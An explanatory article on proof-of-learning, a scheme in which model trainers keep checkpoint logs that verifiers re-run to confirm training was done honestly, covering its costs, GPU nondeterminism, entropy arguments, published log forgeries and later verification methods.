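# Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice (Jia et al., 2021)

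## What the paper set out to prove, and against whom

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine everything it does. Computing them is expensive. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the language model GPT-3, whose training may have cost millions of dollars. Yet anyone who copies the file has exactly what the owner has, and no one can tell from the weights alone who computed them, or whether the trainer followed the procedure they describe or a cheaper one.

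In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a method of the same name for supplying the missing evidence. Whoever trains a model keeps a log of the training as it happens, so that someone else can later re-run parts of it and check whether the same numbers come out. Hengrui Jia and Mohammad Yaghini led the work in Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. The seven authors presented it in May 2021 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference on computer security. They wanted the log to show both that the trainer did the computation the model required and that the trainer carried out the steps correctly, since a trainer can do all the computation and still make mistakes in the steps.

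Owners could already mark a model as theirs, for example with a watermark, which is a set of odd responses that the owner trains into the model and can test for later. Jia and colleagues object that watermarks require changing the training, can make the model worse, and can sometimes be removed. Cryptographers know how to prove that a computation took place, but training is very hard to put into a form that yields such proofs efficiently, as Fang, Jia and colleagues explain in the same group's 2022 follow-up, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The 2021 paper therefore relies on the simplest way to check a computation, which is to repeat it, and gives up a formal guarantee.

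### How training works

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by small corrections. The computer draws a few examples, a batch, from the training data and runs the network on them. A loss function turns the gap between the network's answers and the right answers into a single number. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that number fastest, so the computer moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

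W_i = W_(i−1) − η∇L

W_(i−1) is all the weights before the correction, and W_i is all the weights after it. ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the correction. Each correction is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because it assigns examples to batches at random. In the paper's main experiments, the training set has 50,000 small pictures and a batch has 128, so an epoch takes 390 steps and the full 200 epochs take 78,000. The smaller of the two networks in those experiments has about 270,000 weights.

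Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The weight is currently 2, and the batch has two examples: input 1 with correct output 3, and input 2 with correct output 5. The model outputs 2 and 4, each too low by one, so the loss, the average squared error, is 1. The gradient is −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step changes w to 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3, and the loss on this batch falls to 0.325. The step would have changed w to 2.2 if the batch had contained only the first example, or to 2.4 with only the second.

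Now suppose someone has only the final number, 2.3. It may have come from a start at 2 and steps on both examples, or from a start at 1.5 and a step on the second example alone, so the end point doesn't determine the path. A log records the path, but a dishonest person can work out a path that was never taken and log that instead.

Running the same training step twice on graphics processors gives slightly different numbers, so a re-run will not match the log exactly, and whoever checks the log has to allow small differences.

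### The parties, and the comparison with proof-of-work

The prover claims to have trained the model and submits the training log. The verifier checks the log. The forger has the final weights and wants to produce a log that passes the check without doing the training. In an ownership dispute, the prover is the model's owner, the verifier is a court or similar body, and the forger is whoever took the weights and now claims to own them. In distributed training, where a model's owner divides the work among many machines, each worker is a prover, the owner is the verifier, and the forger is a worker that returns weights it did not properly compute.

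Later papers propose other institutions as the verifier. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) suggest a patent office in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, and the verifier in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) is a regulator. Like Jia and colleagues, Chang and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest.

The name "proof-of-learning" echoes proof-of-work, the cryptographic idea on which Bitcoin runs. In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail*, Dwork and Naor wanted every sender of an e-mail to compute a moderately hard function first, which would take little time for one message but a lot for a million. Jakobsson and Juels (1999) supplied formal definitions in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*. In their example, the verifier picks a random string of bits and computes its hash, a scrambled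 version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The verifier then sends the hash and all but the last few bits of the string to the prover, who has to find the missing bits by trial. If 20 bits are missing, there are about a million candidates, but the verifier can check an answer with a single hash. Jakobsson and Juels call the ratio between the prover's work and the verifier's work the scheme's advantage, which is large in a good scheme.

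Nobody has any use for the 20 bits. Dwork and Naor considered asking senders for a computation that would benefit the recipient, but wrote that they had no candidate. Training is useful to the prover, who would do it anyway, so the only extra burden is keeping the record.

Checking a proof-of-learning takes much more computation than checking a proof-of-work. A verifier can check a hash almost instantly, but can check a training step only by computing it again, so the only way to reduce the work is to re-run fewer steps. Jakobsson and Juels also require the prover to do the work after the verifier sets the puzzle and before the answer arrives. In proof-of-learning, no one sets a puzzle before training, so a forger can take as long as they like to prepare a log.

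### What counts as success

Jia and colleagues state their demands as two inequalities between expected costs, with computation and storage counted together:

cost of checking ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of forging

A verifier who re-ran the whole training would still satisfy the left-hand inequality, so in Jakobsson and Juels's terms an advantage of one is enough. The scheme's security depends on the right-hand inequality, which doesn't rule out every false claim. Someone with the data and the settings can always train a comparable model from scratch and submit the log of that. The paper's term for this is an "honest spoof", since the stolen weights saved that person no work. Chang and colleagues add that an attacker with unlimited resources could try every possible record until the true one turned up, though this would take far more computation than training. Proof-of-Learning aims to rule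 out forged logs (its "dishonest spoofs"), which pass the check but took less computation to make than the training did. If the training took 1,000 hours on some machine, a passing log that took 900 hours to make is forged, and one that took 1,100 is not.

In another respect, the right-hand inequality is very strong, because it covers every possible forgery method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Failed forgery attempts make it more plausible but cannot prove it, while one successful method that takes little computation would refute it.

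Jia et al. also list six goals. An honest log should pass with high probability (correctness), and a forged log should fail with high probability (security). Checking a log should ideally take less computation than training, and should succeed even on hardware different from the prover's. The method should work for models of different types and sizes, and add little overhead to training. The log should be short compared with the number of training steps, and ideally its length should not depend on how long training runs.

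Some of these goals conflict. The verifier has to allow for hardware noise or it will reject genuine logs, but a forger can exploit that allowance. Fang and colleagues treat this as the trade-off between false positives and false negatives that any detection test faces, and say that no one understands the noise precisely enough to find the best balance. A verifier who saves computation by re-running only some of the steps also leaves the rest unchecked.

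### What the forger knows

The forger in the paper has the final weights and the training data, and can alter that data. The forger also knows the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged), the loss function, the optimizer (the variant of the update rule), and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). An employee who steals the model might well have all of this.

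The forger does not know the sources of randomness in the prover's training: the initial weights, the sorting of examples into batches, the random seeds and the hardware noise. In the one-weight example, the forger knows the final weight of 2.3, both training examples and the learning rate of 0.1, but does not know that w started at 2 or that both examples were in the batch. The forger also cannot read the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, because the prover encrypts the log before publishing it. These assumptions fit a thief better than a lazy worker, who has no finished weights to work back from.

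In listing the forger's powers, Jia and colleagues don't say whether the forger knows how large a difference the verifier will accept or which steps it will re-run. They briefly consider a forger who knows how many steps will be re-run. Fang and colleagues assume the forger knows all of this, which seems safer, because Jia and colleagues suggest that the law might prescribe these settings, and a forger could then look them up.

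### Four kinds of forgery

The paper separates a valid log from one that merely passes. In a valid log, every recorded state of the weights follows from the one before it by the training that the log describes. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* has this as a formula, which in the present notation is

d(W_(i+1), g(W_i, x_i)) ≤ δ for every i

where g is the training procedure, x_i the data for that stretch of training, d a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and δ the tolerance, the largest difference the verifier accepts. A log passes when the verifier's check turns up no fault. Honest logs should do so, but so can some invalid ones, because the verifier does not re-run everything. The formula has a loophole of its own, too: if δ is too generous, a log may satisfy it at every step although nobody trained anything.

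Jia and colleagues distinguish four things a forger might try to produce. The one-weight model, with its final weight of 2.3, has a counterpart for each:

- An exact copy of the prover's log ("retraining-based spoofing"). The forger would have to hit on the start at 2 and the batch with both examples.
- A different but valid log for the same weights ("stochastic spoofing"). A start at 1.5 and a step on the second example will do.
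- An invalid log that passes ("structurally correct spoofing"). The forger writes down a start at 2, a step on the first example, and a result of 2.3. The true result is 2.2, but the log passes if the tolerance is 0.15, or if the verifier happens to skip this step.
- A valid log for a near-copy of the model ("distillation-based spoofing"). The forger nudges the weight to 2.31, which performs about as well, and submits a log that really does end at 2.31.

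The later history of the paper's security claim depends mostly on the difference between a valid log that differs from the original and an invalid log that passes verification. To make a valid log for stolen weights, a forger must find a genuine training path that ends at exactly those weights. This takes one line of algebra for a single weight, but no formula is known for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. The mathematical part of Jia and colleagues' case for security concerns how much work it takes to find such a path.

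A forger who settles for an invalid log does not need a path of valid training steps. The forger can put false steps where the verifier will not look, or keep them small enough to pass for hardware noise. How hard this is depends on which steps the verifier checks and how much error it allows, so a proof that gradient descent is hard to reverse would not make it harder. Jia and colleagues recognized this gap, at least in their stated requirements: forging must take as much computation as training even when the forger submits an invalid log that passes verification. Fang and colleagues classed the forgeries that outside researchers later published as invalid logs of this kind.

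## How the training log is written, checked and paid for

Jia and colleagues define the training log as four ordered lists, (W, I, H, A). W contains the checkpoints. I contains the index numbers of the examples in each batch, so that someone with the dataset can rebuild the same batches. H contains signatures of those examples, which are short codes that anyone with the data can recompute and that change if any example changes. A contains auxiliary information, which may include the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function, but in the version that Jia and colleagues built it contains only the hyperparameters.

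### Writing the log

The prover trains as usual while keeping a log. At the start of each epoch, it divides the examples into batches. At each step, it updates the weights on the next batch and records that batch's index numbers and signature, along with the current hyperparameters. Because the weights are large, it saves them only at every k-th step, where k is the checkpointing interval, and leaves a blank in W at the other steps. The index numbers and signature for a batch of 128 pictures fit into less than a kilobyte, while one copy of the smaller network in the experiments takes up about a megabyte.

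Suppose the one-weight model starts at 2. A first step on both examples moves the weight to 2.3, and a second step on the first example alone moves it to 2.44. With k = 2, the log contains the weights 2 and 2.44, the two batches, their signatures, and the learning rate of 0.1 for each step. It leaves out 2.3, which anyone with the data can recompute.

The signatures matter most when the training data is private. In that case, the prover can publish only the signatures and hand over the examples when a verifier asks for them. Without the signatures, a dishonest prover could submit an invented log and construct examples to fit it afterwards. Once training ends, the prover encrypts the log and signs it.

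### Checking the log

The verifier decrypts the log and tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw. It then goes through the log one epoch at a time:

1. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and rank these changes by size.
2. Take the largest change, load the checkpoint from which it starts, and compare the data with the logged signatures.
3. Run k training steps from there, with the logged batches and hyperparameters.
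4. Measure the distance between the result and the next logged checkpoint. This is the reproduction error. If it is greater than the tolerance δ, reject the whole log.
5. Do the same for the next largest change, until Q changes in the epoch have passed.

In the two-step example, the verifier loads 2, runs both steps, and compares its own result with the logged 2.44.

Q limits how many steps the verifier re-runs, and Jia and colleagues want the verifier to choose those with the largest changes. Genuine steps tend to be small because trainers want to avoid overshooting. A forger who wants to save work has to make the same overall change in fewer steps or leave a jump somewhere in the log, and either should show up among the largest changes. A verifier who instead re-ran one randomly chosen step out of the 390 in each epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding a single jump. This argument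 assumes that the forger cannot influence which changes are largest.

### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that the split depends on the number and size of the GPU's computing units, and that the order in which the parts are combined can depend on how long each thread waits for memory. Each training step involves a great many such sums, and the next step starts from the resulting weights.

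Jia and colleagues model this by adding a small random term to the update rule at every step. They prove that the entropy of training, a logarithmic measure of how many paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially, even with the same starting weights and batches. The theorem does not establish how far apart the paths end up, so they measured those distances in experiments.

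Jia et al. judge whether the distance between two models is large by comparing it with a reference distance, which is the distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batches. They use the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. They trained two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 categories, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They then re-ran the training from logged checkpoints with the same batches and divided the largest reproduction error by the reference distance, which is about 71 for ResNet-20.

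| Largest error as a share of the reference distance | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Re-running the whole training | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Re-running the whole training with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Re-running the full ResNet-20 training produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, although re-running single steps closely reproduced the original results. A verifier therefore has to work from checkpoints rather than retrain the whole model and compare the end results.

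The last row refers to a setting in PyTorch, the software library used, that restricts the GPU to operations with repeatable results. It removed less than half of the error for ResNet-20 and none for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues suspect that the setting does not cover the main source of randomness in ResNet-50. Srivastava and colleagues, using the same architecture, got identical weights from repeated runs on one type of GPU, and the weights differed only between runs on different types. The errors in the last row therefore probably come more from the software or hardware of those runs than from any general limit.

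The verifier has to set δ above the largest reproduction error of an honest log and below the reference distance. For single steps of ResNet-20, δ can be anywhere between about 0.07 and 71. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few training updates, but add that the right value depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpointing interval and hyperparameters. The learning rate mattered little, except at the very high value of 1, where training becomes unstable and tiny differences grow quickly.

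A tight δ can cause the verifier to reject an honest prover's log, because a single failed check is enough for rejection. Jia and colleagues treat the checks as independent, so an honest log's chance of passing is the product of its chances of passing each check. If each re-run had a 99.9% chance of landing within δ, a log with one check in each of 200 epochs would pass only about 82% of the time. The verifier therefore needs to set δ somewhat above the expected error.

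### What the log costs

Three formulas describe the resources required, where E is the number of epochs, S is the number of steps per epoch, and |W| is the size of one checkpoint.

- Storage for the prover: (E·S/k)·|W|
- Share of the training that the verifier repeats: Q·k/S
- Expected share of the training data that the verifier sees: 1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E

The third formula follows from the second. If the verifier re-runs a tenth of each epoch, a given example has a nine in ten chance of being missed in any one epoch, and it goes unchecked only if it is missed in all of them. The formula assumes that each example is equally likely to appear in the steps the verifier picks.

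The resource figures below assume 200 epochs of 390 steps each and one check per epoch (Q = 1). The storage figures also assume four bytes per weight, with about 270,000 weights for ResNet-20 and 23 million for ResNet-50.

| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage, ResNet-20 | Storage, ResNet-50 | Training repeated | Data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 7.2 TB | 0.26% | 40% |
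| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 180 GB | 10% | nearly all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 18 GB | 100% | all |

Jia and colleagues emphasize the case in the bottom row. Many trainers already save their weights once per epoch, in case the run crashes or an earlier version turns out to be better, so a log with k = 390 needs no extra checkpoints. The reproduction error also stays well below the reference distance, and on CIFAR-10 it is smaller than the error over a whole run with deterministic operations. But each epoch then has only one interval, so checking only the largest changes no longer reduces the work. The verifier has to repeat every epoch, which takes as much computation as the prover used, so a court would need the computing power of an AI developer.

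At k = 1, checking takes very little computation, but the prover has to store 390 times as many checkpoints as usual. The middle row is a compromise on storage and computation but not on privacy, because the expected number of unseen pictures, out of 50,000, is far below one by the formula.

The amount of computation the verifier does and the amount of training data it sees depend only on the product of Q and k. Checking the single largest 39-step interval in an epoch (Q = 1, k = 39) therefore takes the same computation and reveals as much data as checking the 39 largest single steps (Q = 39, k = 1). Single steps allow a much tighter tolerance because errors have no time to build up, but the prover needs 39 times the storage.

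Saving the weights with 16 bits each instead of 32 halves the storage and, according to Jia and colleagues, adds very little error. To keep the data confidential, they suggest that the prover and verifier run the check together under a cryptographic protocol that hides the examples, though this takes more computation. The formulas leave out the running averages of past gradients that many optimizers keep, which a verifier also needs to resume training from a checkpoint. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde* that for Adam, a widely used optimizer, these averages take up twice as much space as the weights. A complete checkpoint would therefore be three times as large as one that holds only the weights.

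### Re-runs that match exactly

If re-runs matched exactly, the verifier could set δ to zero, and forgers could not pass off false steps as numerical noise. Prover and verifier could also compare 32-byte hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Jia and colleagues considered hashes but rejected them because any difference in the weights produces a completely different hash. Exact matching would not reduce the number of steps to re-run or the data to disclose, and a verifier starting mid-training would still need the weights from that point.

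On identical hardware, exact matching now adds little overhead. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese large language model, is deterministic from end to end. A verifier with the same GPUs in the same arrangement might therefore need no tolerance when checking such a model. But the verifier may well have different machines, especially if a dispute arises years later, and Jia and colleagues wanted checks to work across hardware.

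Srivastava and colleagues get the same results on different GPUs by recording how the prover's GPU rounds. Both parties compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Rounding normally removes small differences between GPUs, but not when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round down to 2 while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The prover therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near a boundary, and the auditor (their name for the verifier) rounds the same way. They got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training ResNet-50 from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The prover's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as before, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

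They also report that their rounding log for GPT-2 needs over 140 times less storage than a proof-of-learning, comparing about 20 MB of rounding decisions per step with a 2.78 GB checkpoint at every step. A prover who saved a checkpoint only every 390 steps would need about 7 MB per step, less than the rounding log. For ResNet-50, the rounding decisions for one step take up about as much space as the weights. Nearly all of this storage is wasted, since the auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but the prover cannot tell in advance which ones.

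Arun and colleagues prevent the disagreement by making every GPU add in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so their software, RepOps, computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one after another. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. For DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, the overhead was 312% on the A100 and 258% on the T4. This version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time.

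Verde, the system RepOps was built for, compares training runs from different companies instead of relying on a single log. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverged, then finds the first operation that differs within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The referee needs very little computing power, but someone has to pay for the training at least twice, and at least one of the companies has to be honest.

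Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it for a complete training run on 48 GPUs. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues released a language model with 1.6 billion weights, along with all its training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the published result. Since no single volunteer could repeat the whole run, the team wants many people to check a few steps each. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard PyTorch, depending on the number of machines, even though the team used 8-bit numbers to speed it up. With the same 16-bit numbers as the standard version, it was about 12 times slower on a single machine. *Hawkeye* (2026) would let the prover train at full speed, because the verifier imitates the arithmetic of the prover's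 GPU on an ordinary processor.

Rhyner and colleagues found a way to make training reproducible that takes less computation, for models trained with 4-bit numbers. The product of two such numbers has so few digits that the GPU can usually add thousands of products without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software uses a quick upper bound to confirm that no rounding can have occurred, and recomputes a sum exactly where the bound is inconclusive. In a test with a language model of 8 billion weights, all 200 training steps were identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and on one GPU or four. Without the method, the loss on the two makes of GPU differed from the first step onwards, at one point by 20%. The method increased the time per step by 12% to 60% for larger inputs and 15% to 77% for smaller ones.

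## The argument that forging a log costs as much as training

A forger has the final weights and must supply a training path that leads to them. Jia and colleagues argue that training can take so many paths that nobody could recover the prover's, and that constructing a different one takes at least as much computation as training. They use entropy to measure the number of possible paths.

### Entropy, forwards and backwards

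Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If each outcome x has probability P(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy adds across independent events while the number of possible outcomes multiplies, so ten tosses have 10 bits of entropy and 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely sequences.

According to Theorem 1, hardware noise makes the entropy of training grow in proportion to the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, so every step adds the same amount of entropy. If the noise could push each step in only two equally likely directions, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would have 78,000 bits of entropy and 2^78,000 possible paths.

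Theorem 2 concerns a forger who works backwards from the final weights:

H(W_(t−1) | W_t) = H(z) + H(η∇L | W_t)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the previous weights when the current ones are known. H(z) is the entropy of the noise in one step, and the last term is the uncertainty about which correction the prover made. In the one-weight model, a final weight of 2.3 could come from 2 with both examples, from 1.5 with the second example alone, or from 2.125 with the first alone. If all three are equally likely, the last term is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Since this term can't be negative, the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one. It has more if several steps can lead to the same weights. Jia and colleagues expect this of neural networks but do not prove it.

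### From many paths to an expensive forgery

The theorems show that a forger is extremely unlikely to reproduce the prover's own log, but the verifier accepts any log whose steps it can reproduce. Entropy measures how many paths there are, not how much computation it takes to find a valid one. A large number of paths might even help the forger, because every valid path to the stolen weights would pass, and the difficulty of finding one depends partly on what share of the paths are valid.

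The claim about cost therefore needs a separate argument. To go back one step, the forger has to find earlier weights that satisfy

W_(t−1) − η∇L(W_(t−1)) = W_t

The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, so without a formula the forger has to guess them, compute the gradient there, and improve the guess. Each attempt takes about as much computation as a training step, so reversing every step should take at least as much as training. Jia and colleagues knew of no way to prove this formally, so they offer it as Conjecture 1, which states that inverting a training run with numerical root-finding methods will always take at least as much computation as training the same model.

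Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only forgers who work backwards through valid steps, not those who build a path forwards or produce an invalid log that passes verification. Jia and colleagues omit these limits in the abstract, where they write that a forger "needs to perform at least as much work" as gradient descent requires.

Without hardware noise, Theorem 1 gives no growth in entropy. But noise is also the reason the verifier needs a tolerance, and Jia and colleagues write that more reproducible training would "facilitate our approach". The forger doesn't know the batches either, which reduces this conflict. The number of ways to sort 50,000 pictures into batches of 128 for a single epoch has more than 100,000 digits. If training were exactly reproducible, the prover would still have plenty of secret information, and the verifier would no longer have to accept small errors.

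### The paper's own attempts at forgery

A forger could try to save computation by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. To test this, Jia and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, for five epochs and then inverted 50 steps at various learning rates. Above a learning rate of 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps, so the log was invalid. The inversion also needed at least about ten times as many gradient computations as training.

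They also inverted 50 steps of the two ResNet models. The largest errors were 4.8% of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 1.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 0.1% and 0.2% when a verifier re-runs honest single steps. A verifier would notice the difference only with a tight tolerance. For ResNet-20, 4.8% is a distance of about 3.4, well within the paper's allowed range of tolerances.

A forger who works backwards must also end up with believable starting weights. Trainers usually draw these from a standard distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the layer's size. The verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check each layer against the distribution the prover names. The test finds the largest gap, across all possible values, between the share of weights below a value and the share the distribution predicts. The log fails if any layer has a p-value below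 0.01, meaning that a genuine random draw would have less than a 1% chance of showing a gap at least that large.

Weights fail this test after very little training. On average, ResNet-20 failed after 7 steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were barely better than chance at classifying pictures. A thief therefore can't pass off stolen weights as a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues also trained models for 50 steps and then inverted all 50, but the recovered starting weights failed the test. For ResNet-20, the lowest p-value was around 10^−28.

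An honest prover can fail the test by chance. If each of 20 layers has a 1% chance of producing a p-value below 0.01, about 18% of genuine random starts will fail. The verifier should use a lower threshold for networks with many layers.

A forger can pass the test by drawing new random weights. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a new model from a random start, fine-tuned the "stolen" model for one epoch, and joined the two logs. Every step was valid except the jump from one model to the other. That jump was about as large as the reference distance and much larger than any genuine step, so a verifier who checked only the largest change in each epoch would have caught it. The forger can't avoid the jump by adding a term to the loss that pulls the new model towards the stolen one, because the forger would have to disclose that term in the log, and it contains the stolen weights.

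Jia and colleagues concede that a forger could get around the largest-updates rule if Q is small or the forger knows it. They suggest using a larger Q, adding random checks, or periodically testing the model's accuracy.

By 2022, two groups, one including the original authors, had used far less computation than training takes to make invalid logs that passed the paper's check.

### Three assumptions behind a secure check

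After this refutation, Fang and colleagues identified three assumptions that must hold for the method to be secure. They call them reproducibility, representativeness and cheapness.

Reproducibility means the error from re-running an honest step stays within a known bound. Jia and colleagues used one fixed tolerance for the whole run, which would make sense if the noise were the same at every step. Fang and colleagues consider that an oversimplification and analyse each step separately. They prove that for any share of honest results the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it, because the share accepted rises continuously towards 100% as the tolerance rises from zero. If forged steps also follow some probability distribution, then for any chosen rate there is a largest tolerance that keeps false acceptances below it.

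Suppose the verifier must set the tolerance to at least 0.05 to accept 99% of honest results, and to at most 0.08 to keep false acceptances below 1%. Any value in that range meets both demands. If the upper limit were 0.03 instead, no value would. The proofs establish that the limits exist, but nobody knows how to calculate them, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights. It is also unknown whether a forger could pass verification even with the best possible tolerance.

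A subset of steps for the verifier to re-run is representative if it contains at least one invalid step whenever the log contains any. It follows almost directly that checking such a subset is as good as checking the whole log. No one has shown how to find a representative subset smaller than the log. Fang and colleagues argue that the selection would have to account for how steps depend on each other, whereas the largest-updates rule uses only the size of each update. Any fixed public rule seems unlikely to work, because a forger who knows it can put invalid steps where the verifier won't check.

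Cheapness is the assumption that, given the data and the final weights, no algorithm can produce a valid log with less computation, on average, than honest training takes. Fang and colleagues prove that if the amount of computation doesn't vary too much, any algorithm that violates this assumption would mostly produce logs that honest training rarely produces, which might give the verifier something to look for. They also calculate how many tries someone would need to get a log with unusually little computation by luck. Suppose honest runs that end at the stolen weights take 1,000 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 50. By their formula, someone would need at least 110 tries to have a two-in-three chance of a run that takes less than 500 hours. Neither result rules out an algorithm that reliably produces valid logs with less computation than training.

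Fang and colleagues also looked for one. The reference distance for ResNet-20 is greater than the length of the weight vector itself (about 55), so a forger has practically no chance of reaching the stolen weights by accident. They then tried to steer the training towards those weights:

- **Reordering the data.** They computed the training step for each picture separately. None of these steps brought a new model closer to the stolen one, either at the start or after 200 epochs.
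- **Inventing data.** They optimized artificial training data to pull the new model towards the stolen weights. This tended to conflict with reducing the training loss, so progress on one often undid progress on the other.
- **Manipulating the optimizer.** They combined past updates so as to approach the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily, but was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training.

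They conclude that there is currently no way to make valid logs for neural networks with little computation, but acknowledge that these experiments can't rule one out. The successful forgeries all exploited the way the verifier checked the log, so a better check could stop them even without a proof that gradient descent is hard to reverse.

### Better checks

One improvement is to scale the tolerance to the size of the step. An error can be tiny compared with the distance between two unrelated models but large compared with the step that the log records. Fang and colleagues propose accepting a step only if

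‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the logged change in the weights, g′ is the change that the verifier gets, and α is a constant. This limits the difference in direction as well as in size: with α = 1, the angle between the two changes must be less than 60 degrees. The rule rejected both known kinds of forgery that exploited the fixed tolerance. It also accepted honest models trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, in all five runs.

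However, α = 1 allows large errors on large steps. In the one-weight model, suppose a false log records a step from 2 to 2.3 where the true result is 2.2. The error of 0.1 is less than the smaller of the two changes, 0.2, so the step passes. To reject it, a verifier would need a smaller α or an additional fixed limit on the error.

Fang and colleagues also stress the signatures of the training data, which force a forger to create all the data before submitting the log, not just the data for the steps the verifier picks. The weights alone aren't always enough to identify the data used to train them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that for some pairs of datasets, every log on one has an exact counterpart on the other with the same weights, so training on either can reach exactly the same set of models.

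Chang and colleagues observed in 2024 that no one had yet fixed the weakness in schemes based on re-running, and they took a different approach. Their verifier constructs artificial data that would reproduce part of the logged path, trains new models on it, and tests them on real examples. If the path came from genuine training, the new models should learn something useful from the artificial data. The method stopped the forgeries they tested, and their theoretical analysis covers two broad classes of attack, but not every possible attack.

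The verifier can also wait until the prover has committed to the log, then choose at random which parts to check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for scientists who want to verify each other's models. The scientist first publishes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure. During training, they commit to each epoch's checkpoints with a single hash. The verifier then draws ten segments of 50 steps each, re-runs them, and divides each error by the distance the weights moved in its own re-run. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model and re-runs parts of its training. A separate statistical test compares the gradients the scientist reported with those from the reference run.

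Nguyen and colleagues tested the scheme on 1,620 training runs of three types of small network. It rejected none of the honest runs for two types and 4.4% of them for the third. It caught every run in which the scientist reversed the signs of some gradients or corrupted some of the training data. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of bad runs caught with the share of rejections that were correct, were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 out of 1.

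Some runs with fabricated segments passed verification. If a fraction s of a run's segments is fabricated and every fabricated segment fails when checked, the run's chance of passing k random checks is at most (1 − s)^k.

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted maximum passing, k = 10 | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | none |

The excess over the prediction in the first row is mostly due to chance. But one run passed even though the verifier had selected a partly fabricated segment, because the tolerance was loose. The error was 58% of the distance moved, and the limit was 65%. The statistical test could not distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones because the forger had copied genuine statistics, so nearly all detections came from re-running segments. To catch 95% of runs that are one-tenth fabricated, a verifier would need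 to re-run 29 segments.

Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. The networks had at most about 500,000 weights. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to pass re-execution, and they simulated the random draws without building the commitment system.

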